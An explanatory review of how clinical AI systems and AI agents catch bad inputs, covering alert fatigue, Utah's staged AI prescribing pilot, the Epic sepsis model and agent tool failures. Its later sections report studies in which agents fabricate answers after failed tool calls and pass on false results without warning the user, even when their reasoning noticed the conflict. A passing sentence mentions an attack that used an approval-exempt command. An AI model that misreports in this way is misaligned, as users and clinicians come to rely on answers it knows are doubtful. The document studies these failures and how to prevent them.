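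By Chow's rule, a flag with a 9% chance of being real is worth three minutes if a wrong dose would do enough harm. But people stop reading alerts. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the evidence and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. A perfect reviewer would override 91% of the flags in the first column of the table, so these figures don't prove carelessness. It matters more whether clinicians override the right alerts. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that clinicians overrode 53% of 157,483 alerts, and that only about half of the overrides were appropriate.

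People become less likely to act on alerts as they receive more of them, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit.

People may miss errors because they are rare, even when they do look. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Checking a weight is a different task, but if pharmacists also missed 16% of the real flags, the pipeline would stop about 40 of the 50 bad weights instead of 47 or 48.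 A detector's sensitivity is therefore an upper limit on what the whole procedure catches.

### What people do with a score or a suggestion

Software can show how unfamiliar an input is instead of giving a yes-or-no alert. Park and colleagues tried this with models for skin lesions, lung sounds and Parkinson's disease, converting the output of an out-of-distribution detector into a "confidence score" from 0 to 100. Inputs within the range that covered 95% of the familiar data scored 90 or more, and all others scored lower.

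Park and colleagues then showed 192 members of the public 24 hypothetical results each, half with the score and half without. People trusted a result more when its score was high and less when it was low. The effect on trust was moderate (0.39 on a scale where 0.1 is small and 0.5 is large), and the effect on willingness to make a medical decision was smaller (0.18). High scores had a larger effect than low ones, so the display was better at reassuring people than at warning them. The researchers note that participants had nothing at stake and that the study did not test wrong scores.

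Wrong scores would occur in practice. The lung-sound model classified 78.5% of familiar recordings correctly but only 2.1% of recordings from a different stethoscope. The Mahalanobis detector caught just 46% of those unfamiliar recordings, and the other 54% would have received a score of 90 or more. Calling the score "confidence" makes this worse, because it measures how familiar the recording looks, but a patient who sees "confidence: 93" will probably take it as the chance that the diagnosis is right.

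Even experts can show automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion over other evidence, including their own judgement. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, along with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
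|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

A pharmacist who receives a flagged order with "660 mg" already filled in could be influenced in the same way. A safer screen might show the child's age, the weight and the reason for the flag, and reveal the proposed dose only after the pharmacist has judged whether the weight is plausible. The hospital can also measure its reviewers' attention by inserting known bad cases, as airports do when they add pictures of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags.

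### Utah's staged review

A pilot program for prescribing acne medication, which began in Utah in October 2026, reduces human review in steps. Nolla Health's app, Nolla Derm, collects a questionnaire and a face scan from adults and can issue a first prescription without a doctor's visit. The table is based on the company's own account, quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

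| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

Other accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third, but the order of the steps is the same. Physicians can stop a bad prescription only in the first stage. In the second, they can still find every visible error, but a patient may already have used the wrong cream for days.

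The pilot also limits the harm that an undetected bad input can do. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, the system can only choose from preapproved treatments, doesn't offer oral drugs and doesn't cover severe acne. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical adviser said that patients have weekly check-ins and that those who aren't getting good results go to a clinician. This can catch some bad inputs late. If a poor photograph led to the wrong treatment, the lack of improvement might bring the patient to a clinician even if nobody had noticed that the photograph was poor.

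To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state, at least 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. Neither target is a good test of how the system handles rare bad inputs. If three of the first 100 patients upload misleading photographs and the system gets all three wrong, agreement can still be 97%. If the true rate of serious adverse events were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 patients.

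It also matters who agrees with the system's prescriptions, and one of the physicians overseeing the pilot is the chief medical adviser. However, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows the company to share data with state-vetted outside auditors, who could repeat the physicians' reviews without knowing what the system had prescribed.

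The consumer group Public Citizen, which objects to such schemes in general, warns in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is a fair description of the third stage, but a physician who had to approve every prescription indefinitely might start approving them by habit. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases, so the physician would find something to change in fewer than one in 25.

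### What a sample can catch

If a fault affects a share q of prescriptions, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one of them is:

- chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose the app issues 300 prescriptions a month in the third stage and a physician reviews 30. A fault that affects 10% of prescriptions, such as an update that distorts photographs from a popular phone, has a 96% chance of appearing in the first month's sample. A fault that affects 1% has only a 26% chance. Reaching 95% would take about ten months of samples, but the third stage can last only about nine, because the pilot runs for a year and the first two stages take at least twelve weeks.

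Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find common faults and drift, but a poor way to protect individual patients. A 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing a given bad prescription, and by the time a physician finds one, the patient already has the drug. The physician may also review a bad prescription without recognising it. If a patient leaves an allergy off the questionnaire, the physician sees the same incomplete answers as the AI system and has no reason to object.

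A hospital can learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling some groups more heavily, such as patients with new phone models or photographs that an OOD detector scored as borderline. It should still review a random sample of unflagged cases, because reviewing only flagged cases cannot show how many bad inputs the detector missed. Nolla's third stage does both by adding every escalation and side effect to the random sample.

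A staged scheme also needs a rule for returning to an earlier stage. In Utah's separate pilot for prescription renewals, run by the company Doctronic, physician review restarts for each drug class. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in a class before the system can act alone in that class, and about 10% are then sampled at random. Review should also restart when the model changes, because agreement on the first 100 patients is weak evidence about a model introduced after the 600th.

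## What do hospital deployments show about where bad inputs are caught?

No hospital has published a comparison of model-level and system-level detection on the same patients. The evidence comes instead from safety reports, which cover many devices in little detail, and from a few deployments where researchers recorded what happened to bad inputs.

### What safety reports count as an input problem

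In the United States, manufacturers must report to the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. Between 2015 and October 2021, the database gained 266 reports on 25 devices that researchers could confirm used machine learning. Two investigators independently classified each report by the problem that contributed most to the event.

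| Main problem | Reports | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device captured no data | 203 | 76% | A mammography scan stops partway through |
| The device captured faulty data | 15 | 6% | Part of the image is missing |
| A user set up or entered something wrongly | 11 | 4% | A radiotherapy patient's jaw is 1 cm out of position |
| The algorithm gave a wrong result | 25 | 9% | A contraceptive app mispredicts ovulation |
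| Someone used the device against its instructions | 7 | 3% | A consumer relies on a heart-rhythm monitor during a heart attack |

In the first two rows, data input is the top contributor, with 218 reports, or 82%. Most of these reports describe broken machinery, such as compression plates that moved unexpectedly, parts that came loose, and scanners that overheated or would not switch on. Checking the data more carefully would not have fixed these faults, so the 218 reports are not a strong case for input gates.

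One mammography device also supplied 184 of the 266 reports. If all 184 were faults in capturing data, as nearly all seem to have been, such faults made up only 41% of the other 82 reports. An input check might plausibly have stopped only the faulty data, the user errors and the uses against instructions. Together these account for at most 33 reports, or 12% of the total, not far above the 25 for algorithm errors.

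The reports also show that getting a new input can harm patients when it means repeating a scan, though not when it means weighing a child again. Patients came to harm in 43 cases, and in 23 of those the harm was extra exposure to X-rays, mostly because staff had to repeat a failed scan.

Problems with how people used a device were rare, but they led to harm in 10 of 18 reports (56%), compared with 33 of 248 (13%) for problems with the device itself, a ratio of 4.2 (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). Part of this gap may come from the reporting rules. Manufacturers have to report some malfunctions that hurt nobody, but they may never hear about a user's harmless mistake.

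In five of the reports, people having a heart attack used a consumer heart monitor and got the result "normal sinus rhythm". At least one of them delayed seeking care. The recordings may have been good, because a heart attack doesn't always disturb the rhythm, and the device was only meant to detect irregular rhythms. An anomaly detector might therefore have found nothing wrong with them. An app that asked about chest pain before it showed a result could have told these users to call an ambulance.

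In 11 reports, users caught the error before it did harm, for example by spotting an excessive dose of insulin or radiation before the patient received it. But in another case, someone planning radiotherapy at home on a small laptop moved the target with an accidental click. The plan later passed human review, and the patient's first treatment hit the wrong place.

### What the reports leave out

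Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) later analyzed the same database in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* and got very different results. They examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, and the two with the most reports were a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter with an app. The two analyses started from different lists of AI devices, and the results of each depend mostly on a handful of products. Neither can show how often AI devices in general receive bad inputs.

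Most reports on the microbe machine were about misidentified microbes. The machine compares a sample with a library of known profiles, and Babic and colleagues attribute many of the errors to limits in that library. A microbe missing from the library would be an out-of-distribution input. The reporting system has only three categories (malfunction, injury and death), so manufacturers have no standard way to record that an input was unfamiliar or that the patient population had changed.

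The reports also often lack basic facts. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, 32% lacked its date and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. Two reports were classified as "death", although neither narrative linked the death to the device. Investigators can rarely tell whether a bad input or a bad algorithm caused a problem without knowing where and how the device was used.

Of 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, 40 had been recalled a total of 113 times, and 85 of those recalls involved software. One product's software could itself create a bad input by bringing up another patient's images when a doctor compared scans.

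Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for early signs of a recall among 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. They combined FDA reports with safety notices from 18 European countries. Of the 31 devices with reported usage problems, 12 were recalled (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (4%). After adjustment for other factors, devices with usage problems had about three times the recall rate of the others, but the 95% credible interval for that ratio ran from 0.97 to 10.7, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

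Reports with too little information to classify were associated with a similar increase. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report or notice in either source. A hospital that waited for public warnings would have had none for about half the devices that manufacturers later recalled.

### The Epic sepsis model when COVID-19 arrived

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model in 2018 that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes from data in the record. If the risk passes a threshold, staff get an alert.

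In spring 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan reported that they were getting too many sepsis alerts. The hospital paused the alerts in April, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts at Michigan and 23 other hospitals, using an alert threshold of 6 and counting at most one alert per patient per day.

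| Week beginning, in days after the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The model could raise a false alert even when every input was correct. A nurse could accurately record a COVID-19 patient's fever, but fever had become a weaker sign of the bacterial infections that the model was built to find. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe the alerts as spurious and say that the hospital's AI governance committee, which one of them chaired, switched the model off.

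The alert counts don't prove that the alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. Even correct alerts could have overwhelmed the nurses. The pause made sense either way, because the staff could no longer use the alerts as intended.

A control chart of the share of patients with an alert might have raised the alarm sooner. In the eight weeks before the first cases, that share averaged 9.0%, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points, which puts the upper three-sigma limit at 10.3%. The share reached 10.6% in the week beginning on day 7, at least a week before Michigan's pause. A chart of the number of alerts would have stayed within its limits until the week beginning on day 21, because the number of patients was falling. A single hospital's figures would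 vary more than these pooled ones, so its limits would have been wider and its alarm probably later. The chart also wouldn't have shown staff whether to trust the alerts.

### Poor predictions from ordinary inputs

The model had performed badly before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. It raised alerts for 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%).

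According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, much of the problem was how sepsis was defined during development. Epic relied on billing records and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, so the model learned to predict cases that clinicians had already recognised. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses by reducing false alarms. A higher threshold would also miss more cases. Input checks could not have corrected the flawed definition, since the model made most of its errors on ordinary patients.

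In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the old version at every site. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

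Epic found that the new version's scores varied widely during a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and recommended leaving those scores out. Wong, Currey and colleagues did so, which removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases from the test, depending on the site. A rule can detect every missing blood count, but it cannot supply a prediction for a patient who already has sepsis. Hospitals that follow Epic's advice need another way to screen those patients, such as a check by a nurse.

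The right alert threshold also varied between hospitals. To catch 60% of the sepsis cases included in the test, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases, even though nothing in the data would have looked wrong. At thresholds that caught 60% of these cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, so most alerts were false.

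### A sepsis model that can abstain

COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, includes its own detector for unfamiliar patients. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues described it in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (2021). It works in three steps:

1. A neural network turns the patient's data into a list of features.
2. The detector compares those features with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis.
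3. If the patient resembles neither group closely enough, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" instead of giving a risk score.

This detection happens in the model, because the comparison uses the working network's own features. It can detect unusual combinations of measurements, including some caused by entry errors, without a separate rule for each.

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) reported on its use in two emergency departments in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*. They compared patients with sepsis treated before and after the launch, 6,217 in total, and found that deaths in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points, or 17% in relative terms. This is better evidence of benefit than most hospital AI has. But other changes in care could have contributed, and the study did not separate the effect of the "indeterminate" label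 from that of the rest of the system, so it can't show whether a simple check for missing or impossible values would have done as well.

### Retinal screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so clinics photograph patients' eyes to look for early signs. In Thailand, nurses took the photographs, made a first assessment and sent the images to an ophthalmologist. Patients could wait weeks for a result. Google supplied a deep-learning system that could assess the images during the visit. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics.

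In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%, because they did not meet its quality standard. Many problems came from the rooms. A patient's pupils need to be wide for a clear photograph, but only two of the 11 clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken.

When the system rejected an image, the nurse could retake it, but the new photograph might be just as poor. Under the original study rules, the clinic then had to refer the patient to an ophthalmologist, even if the nurse could see no sign of disease. For some patients, that meant travelling to a distant hospital and losing a day's work. One nurse said she could read some blurred images that the system couldn't.

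The researchers later changed the rules so that an eye specialist would review rejected images together with the patient's records before the clinic made a referral. This review was less burdensome than the previous default, and the system still didn't have to accept images it was not built to assess. A darker room would have helped even more by preventing poor images. Google gives its own account of the fieldwork in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

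The model itself may have checked image quality. In earlier Google research, published by Gulshan, Peng and colleagues in 2016, a single network predicted both eye disease and whether an image was good enough to grade. Either way, the clinics needed a procedure outside the model for handling rejected images. The fieldwork relied on observation and interviews, so it doesn't show how many rejections prevented a wrong diagnosis and how many were needless.

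In a later study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) measured the system's accuracy on 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. The system detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists who read the same images, and both correctly cleared about 95% of patients without it. Screening led to referrals for 31.5% of patients, but this figure combines suspected disease, poor vision and ungradable images, so it can't be used to work out how many referrals the quality check alone caused.

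Screening programmes also have to find poor images that the software accepts. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes an evaluation of 20,258 screening episodes in England, in which software took over the first reading. People assessed every image that the software marked as diseased and a random 10% of those it marked as clear. Only that 10% sample could reveal a poor photograph that the software had wrongly marked as clear.

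### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model to check clinicians' work during a visit. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) evaluated the tool, AI Consult, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, a joint study by Penda and OpenAI. AI Consult used GPT-4o and ran in the background at several points, for example after the clinician recorded the patient's history or chose a diagnosis. It sorted its findings into three colours:

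| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | Decide whether to read the comment |
| Red | Possible safety problem | Read the comment before continuing |

This design addresses two of the ways language models let bad inputs through. The software instructs the model to look for problems, so the model doesn't have to raise them unprompted while doing something else. A red finding also interrupts the clinician, so it can't be buried in a long reply. The clinician still makes the decision. Detection depends on the model, but the pipeline starts the check and enforces the pause.

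The study compared visits by clinicians with and without AI Consult, covering 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed the records of a sample of these visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The largest reduction was in history-taking errors, which fell by 32%. This result is the most relevant to catching bad inputs, because when a patient's history is incomplete, every later decision is missing an input.

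The reviewers worked from the same kind of record as the model, so both could have missed a plausible but false entry. Some of the improvement in history-taking could have come from clinicians writing down more of what they already asked. Patients' reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the groups, so the study is stronger evidence of better recorded care than of better health. Penda later joined PATH, a global health organisation, in a randomised trial designed to measure the effect on patients.

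After Penda installed the tool, clinicians at first left more than a third of visits with an unresolved red finding. Penda then had colleagues coach them and managers track how often they responded, and the share fell to about a fifth. Korom and colleagues credit this active rollout with much of the benefit. At a hospital that bought the same model without the coaching, staff might ignore the alerts.

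### Checks in routine use

Hospitals that describe their input checks rarely publish how often those checks fire. The radiotherapy programme described earlier did publish its counts, but it monitored the model's outputs rather than its inputs.

*Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment* (Hawkins, Olson and colleagues, 2023) describes software at the University of California, San Francisco, that used the labels on each scan to choose a model. An exam went to the hip fracture model only if it was an X-ray, its description was "PELVIS" and it came from one of the selected scanners. In a pilot with 200 exams over 13 weeks, a member of staff also checked the quality and relevance of every image before the doctors evaluating the model saw its results.

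The manual check took about a minute per exam, or a little over three hours for the whole pilot. At that rate, 15 exams a week take only about 15 minutes, but a department with 300 exams a day would need about five hours of staff time daily. Hawkins and colleagues don't report how many images the reviewer rejected, so another hospital can't judge whether the labels alone would have been enough.

Drift monitoring raises a different problem, because inputs can change without harming the model's performance. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, using past chest X-rays from when COVID-19 arrived. Drift detectors detected the change in the images, but the classifier's overall accuracy stayed about the same. Monitoring only accuracy would have missed the change, and switching off the model at every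 drift alarm would have deprived the hospital of a tool that still worked. At Michigan, by contrast, the alerts had become a direct burden on nurses.

Finlayson and colleagues recommend dividing the work between clinicians and a governance committee. The committee should track new scanners, software updates and statistical changes in the model's inputs and outputs. Clinicians should report predictions that conflict with their own judgement, and changes in practice that the committee might not know about. For example, an update to the record system can change how a variable is defined. Every value would still look valid, and a clinician might notice only that the model was behaving oddly with some patients.

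*All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that hospitals should test each model on their own data before launch and keep repeating the test. It suggests first running the model silently, so that staff can compare its predictions with patients' outcomes before anyone acts on the predictions. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that only 61% of surveyed hospitals using predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data. The others would have no local baseline for noticing that a model had got worse.

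## How do builders of AI agents divide the checking?

An AI agent works in a loop. The scaffold gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model proposes a tool call, and the scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt for the next step. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer or the run reaches a limit. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* divides tools into three types: data tools, which search the web, read documents or query databases; action tools, which send emails or update records; and orchestration tools, which are other agents that take on part of the work.

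Most of an agent's inputs therefore arrive after the user's request. They include web pages, database replies, reports from other agents and the agent's own notes from earlier in the task. If 1% of tool results are wrong and the errors are independent, an agent that reads 40 has a 33% chance of receiving at least one wrong result.

When an agent accepts a wrong result from a tool, its later steps build on the error. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks that required them to look up a fact and use it in a calculation. Average accuracy was above 98% when both tools returned correct results, and between 20% and 26% when both returned wrong ones.

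### A failed laboratory lookup

Suppose a doctor asks a hospital agent to renew a patient's potassium supplement. The agent calls a tool that lists abnormal lab results from the past week. The lab database is down, and the wrapper (the code that connects the database to the agent) returns an empty list instead of an error. The patient's potassium is dangerously high, but the agent writes "no abnormal results" in its notes. Ten steps later, it reads that note and drafts the prescription.

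| Point in the loop | What could stop the error | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | It returns "database unavailable" instead of an empty list | System |
| Scaffold, before the model reads the result | A check finds that the patient gave blood this morning but has no results | System |
| Model, reading the result | It asks for all results, normal ones included, and reports that there are none | Model |
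| Model, writing the note | It writes "the lookup returned nothing" instead of "no abnormal results" | Model |
| Scaffold, before the action | A rule blocks potassium orders unless the record has a recent potassium value | System |
| Approval | The doctor sees that the potassium value is missing | System |

This fault is easiest to fix in the wrapper, because the wrapper is the last component that receives the original error. The rule before the action covers more causes, because it would block the order whether the database was down, the blood sample was lost or nobody had requested the test.

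Wrappers and the interfaces behind them are common sources of such faults. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examined 15 biomedical tools and confirmed 91 cases in which a call appeared to succeed but information was missing or misleading. It traced 52 to the tools' programming interfaces (APIs) and 25 to wrappers. Because the tests targeted faults suspected from the documentation, the counts show where silent failures arise but not how often.

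An explicit error message helps, though perhaps less than one would expect. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) varied a tool's reply at the same point in a task. Agents presented a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it reported that the data were unavailable. The laboratory lookup may be more dangerous than the empty results in this experiment. An empty list is obviously not a sales total, but an agent checking for abnormal results can take it to mean that there are none.

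### What the toolkits provide

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes two kinds of control in the company's agent toolkit, so developers don't have to build every check themselves. Guardrails automatically validate inputs, outputs or tool behaviour, while human review pauses the run so that "a person or policy" can approve or reject a sensitive action. The table combines these with other common scaffold measures.

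| Measure | What it does | What still depends on the working model |
|---|---|---|
| Typed tool schema | Rejects calls with unknown or malformed parameters | Correcting the call |
| Explicit error message | Tells the model what failed | Responding sensibly |
| Input guardrail | Checks the user's request before the main model runs | Nothing, if code or another model does the checking |
| Tool guardrail | Checks the arguments or result of a tool call | The same |
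| Output guardrail | Checks the final answer before it leaves the system | The same |
| Retry limit | Stops repeated calls | Choosing another approach |
| Permissions | Restrict which tools and data the agent can use | Nothing |
| Human approval | Pauses before cancellations, edits or shell commands | Any summary that the person relies on |

The input guardrail would not catch the failed laboratory lookup, because it checks the user's request before the lookup returns an empty list. An output guardrail might also pass the final answer, which would be well written and harmless in tone. A tool guardrail is the natural place for this check, because it could reject any empty list that comes without a success code and the number of results searched. OpenAI's sample code shows a tool guardrail that instead inspects the arguments before the tool runs.

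When retrying calls, a scaffold should treat requests for information differently from actions. A second laboratory query does no harm and may succeed if the database has recovered. But Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found that sending every call twice repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run on average.

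How well human approval works depends on which actions require it and what the person sees. Claude Code asked for approval before many commands, but the attack described earlier used one that was exempt. In the potassium case, a doctor who sees only "no abnormal results, renew supplement?" has little reason to refuse. The approval screen should show the latest potassium value and its date, taken directly from the record, so that a failed lookup leaves a visible blank.

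### Do agents notice silent failures?

Agents notice explicit errors much more often than wrong results that look normal. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families on multi-step tasks, with one fault inserted into each task. Some faults produced an error message, such as a timeout. Others altered the result without warning, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

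The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a silently wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing had gone wrong, so the 58.8% figure overstates how well they detected silent faults.

Silent faults also caused much larger drops in task success in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The table shows the share of tasks that two of the nine models tested completed when a fault affected only the first call to a tool, so that a retry would have fixed it.

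| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 77% | 71% |
| Explicit error | 49% | 60% |
| Silently wrong result | 6% | 7% |
| Silently wrong result, with a prompt about tool failures | 28% | 43% |

The prompt included a warning that tools might fail and instructions for recovering. Kraishan tried a weaker version, a single line instructing two Claude models to check whether each result was as expected, and found no improvement. General advice to be careful may therefore do little unless the prompt also describes the likely faults and how to handle them.

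Zhu and colleagues found that the ability to recover from faults improved more slowly with model size than ordinary task success did. Among six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in task success and 4.9 points in recovery.

Studies disagree on whether step-by-step reasoning helps agents notice faults. In Kraishan's experiment, reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families, although they changed their plans more often. But when Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from reasoning before each action, the share of fabricated answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Yang and colleagues also found that two Qwen models accepted fewer plausible errors with reasoning switched on. Some of the difference may come from how the studies measured noticing, since Kraishan counted only doubts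 that an agent expressed in its replies.

Missing data is especially difficult. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) removed evidence from tool results, and the best model on these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded in only 27.8%. A human reviewer checked 60 of the tasks and judged that in 68% the remaining data were enough to recover the answer at least partly, so many of the failures were avoidable, though not all.

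### Noticing a problem and passing it on anyway

Yang and colleagues replaced correct tool results with plausible false ones and counted how often 14 models used the false content in their final answers. The models used it for 68.0% of web searches, 40.1% of summaries from another agent and 35.5% of calculations. On search questions that a model got right without tools, false results still changed its answer 56.4% of the time. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, used the false search results about half the time.

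When two Qwen reasoning models passed on a wrong calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%. Yet across the search and calculation tasks, the 14 models warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that used false content. These agents had the same problem as the reasoning models that expressed doubt about unanswerable questions but answered them anyway.

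Models also seem to trust code output more than they should. Yang and colleagues gave six models the same wrong calculations, either as tool output or as information from the user. The models accepted 40.2% of them from the tool and only 1.8% from the user. The setups differed in other ways, such as whether the model could call tools, so the source of the calculations may not explain the whole gap.

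In three models, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to distinguish correct from corrupted calculations almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.993). This makes a model-level alarm look feasible, at least for calculations. Using the same signal to change the models' behaviour worked less well. Strong adjustments made all three models accept fewer false tool results but also lowered their accuracy when the tool was right.

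### Warning the model or withholding the result

If a model can notice a problem and still pass it on, a better detector may not be enough. Dip and colleagues tested this by comparing a scaffold that warned the model about a suspicious result with one that withheld the result. Their agents counted the catalogue records that met certain conditions, and faults made the catalogue return a wrong number that looked normal.

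Their scaffold, SilentGuard, checks each count by sending extra queries. For any two conditions A and B, a correct database should satisfy:

- number with A and B + number with A but not B = number with A

Suppose a patient has 40 laboratory results from the past week, six of them abnormal. Queries for the number of abnormal results, normal results and all results should return 6, 34 and 40. If the database ignores the filter for abnormal results, all three queries return 40. The scaffold can detect this fault without knowing the right answer, because the abnormal and normal counts should add up to the total.

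The table shows the share of faulty runs in which the agent reported a wrong count.

| Model | No check | Warning | Warning and permission to answer "cannot be determined" | Result withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models, average | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

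A warning was nearly enough for GPT-5.6 Sol but did little for most of the other models. Permission to abstain helped, but error rates among the open models still ranged from 0% to 59%. Withholding the result worked for every model. The warning also lowered Sol's accuracy on fault-free tasks from 98.6% to 77.8%, while withholding did not.

Withholding results also works only as well as the check that flags them. Dip and colleagues used another language model to judge the results. Blocking the results it flagged still left 70.8% of answers wrong when the model was not given the extra queries, compared with 6.1% when it was.

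SilentGuard mostly prevents wrong answers by giving no answer. With faults in a quarter of runs, the share of cases answered fell from 90% to 67%, and the error rate among those answers fell from 24.6% to 3.3%. This is a good trade for a potassium order, provided that someone receives the unanswered cases.

Having the scaffold repair the result automatically is riskier. On six new kinds of fault, an automatic repair system found 79 correct counts to SilentGuard's 41, but it also released 102 wrong ones to SilentGuard's 53. It marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified.

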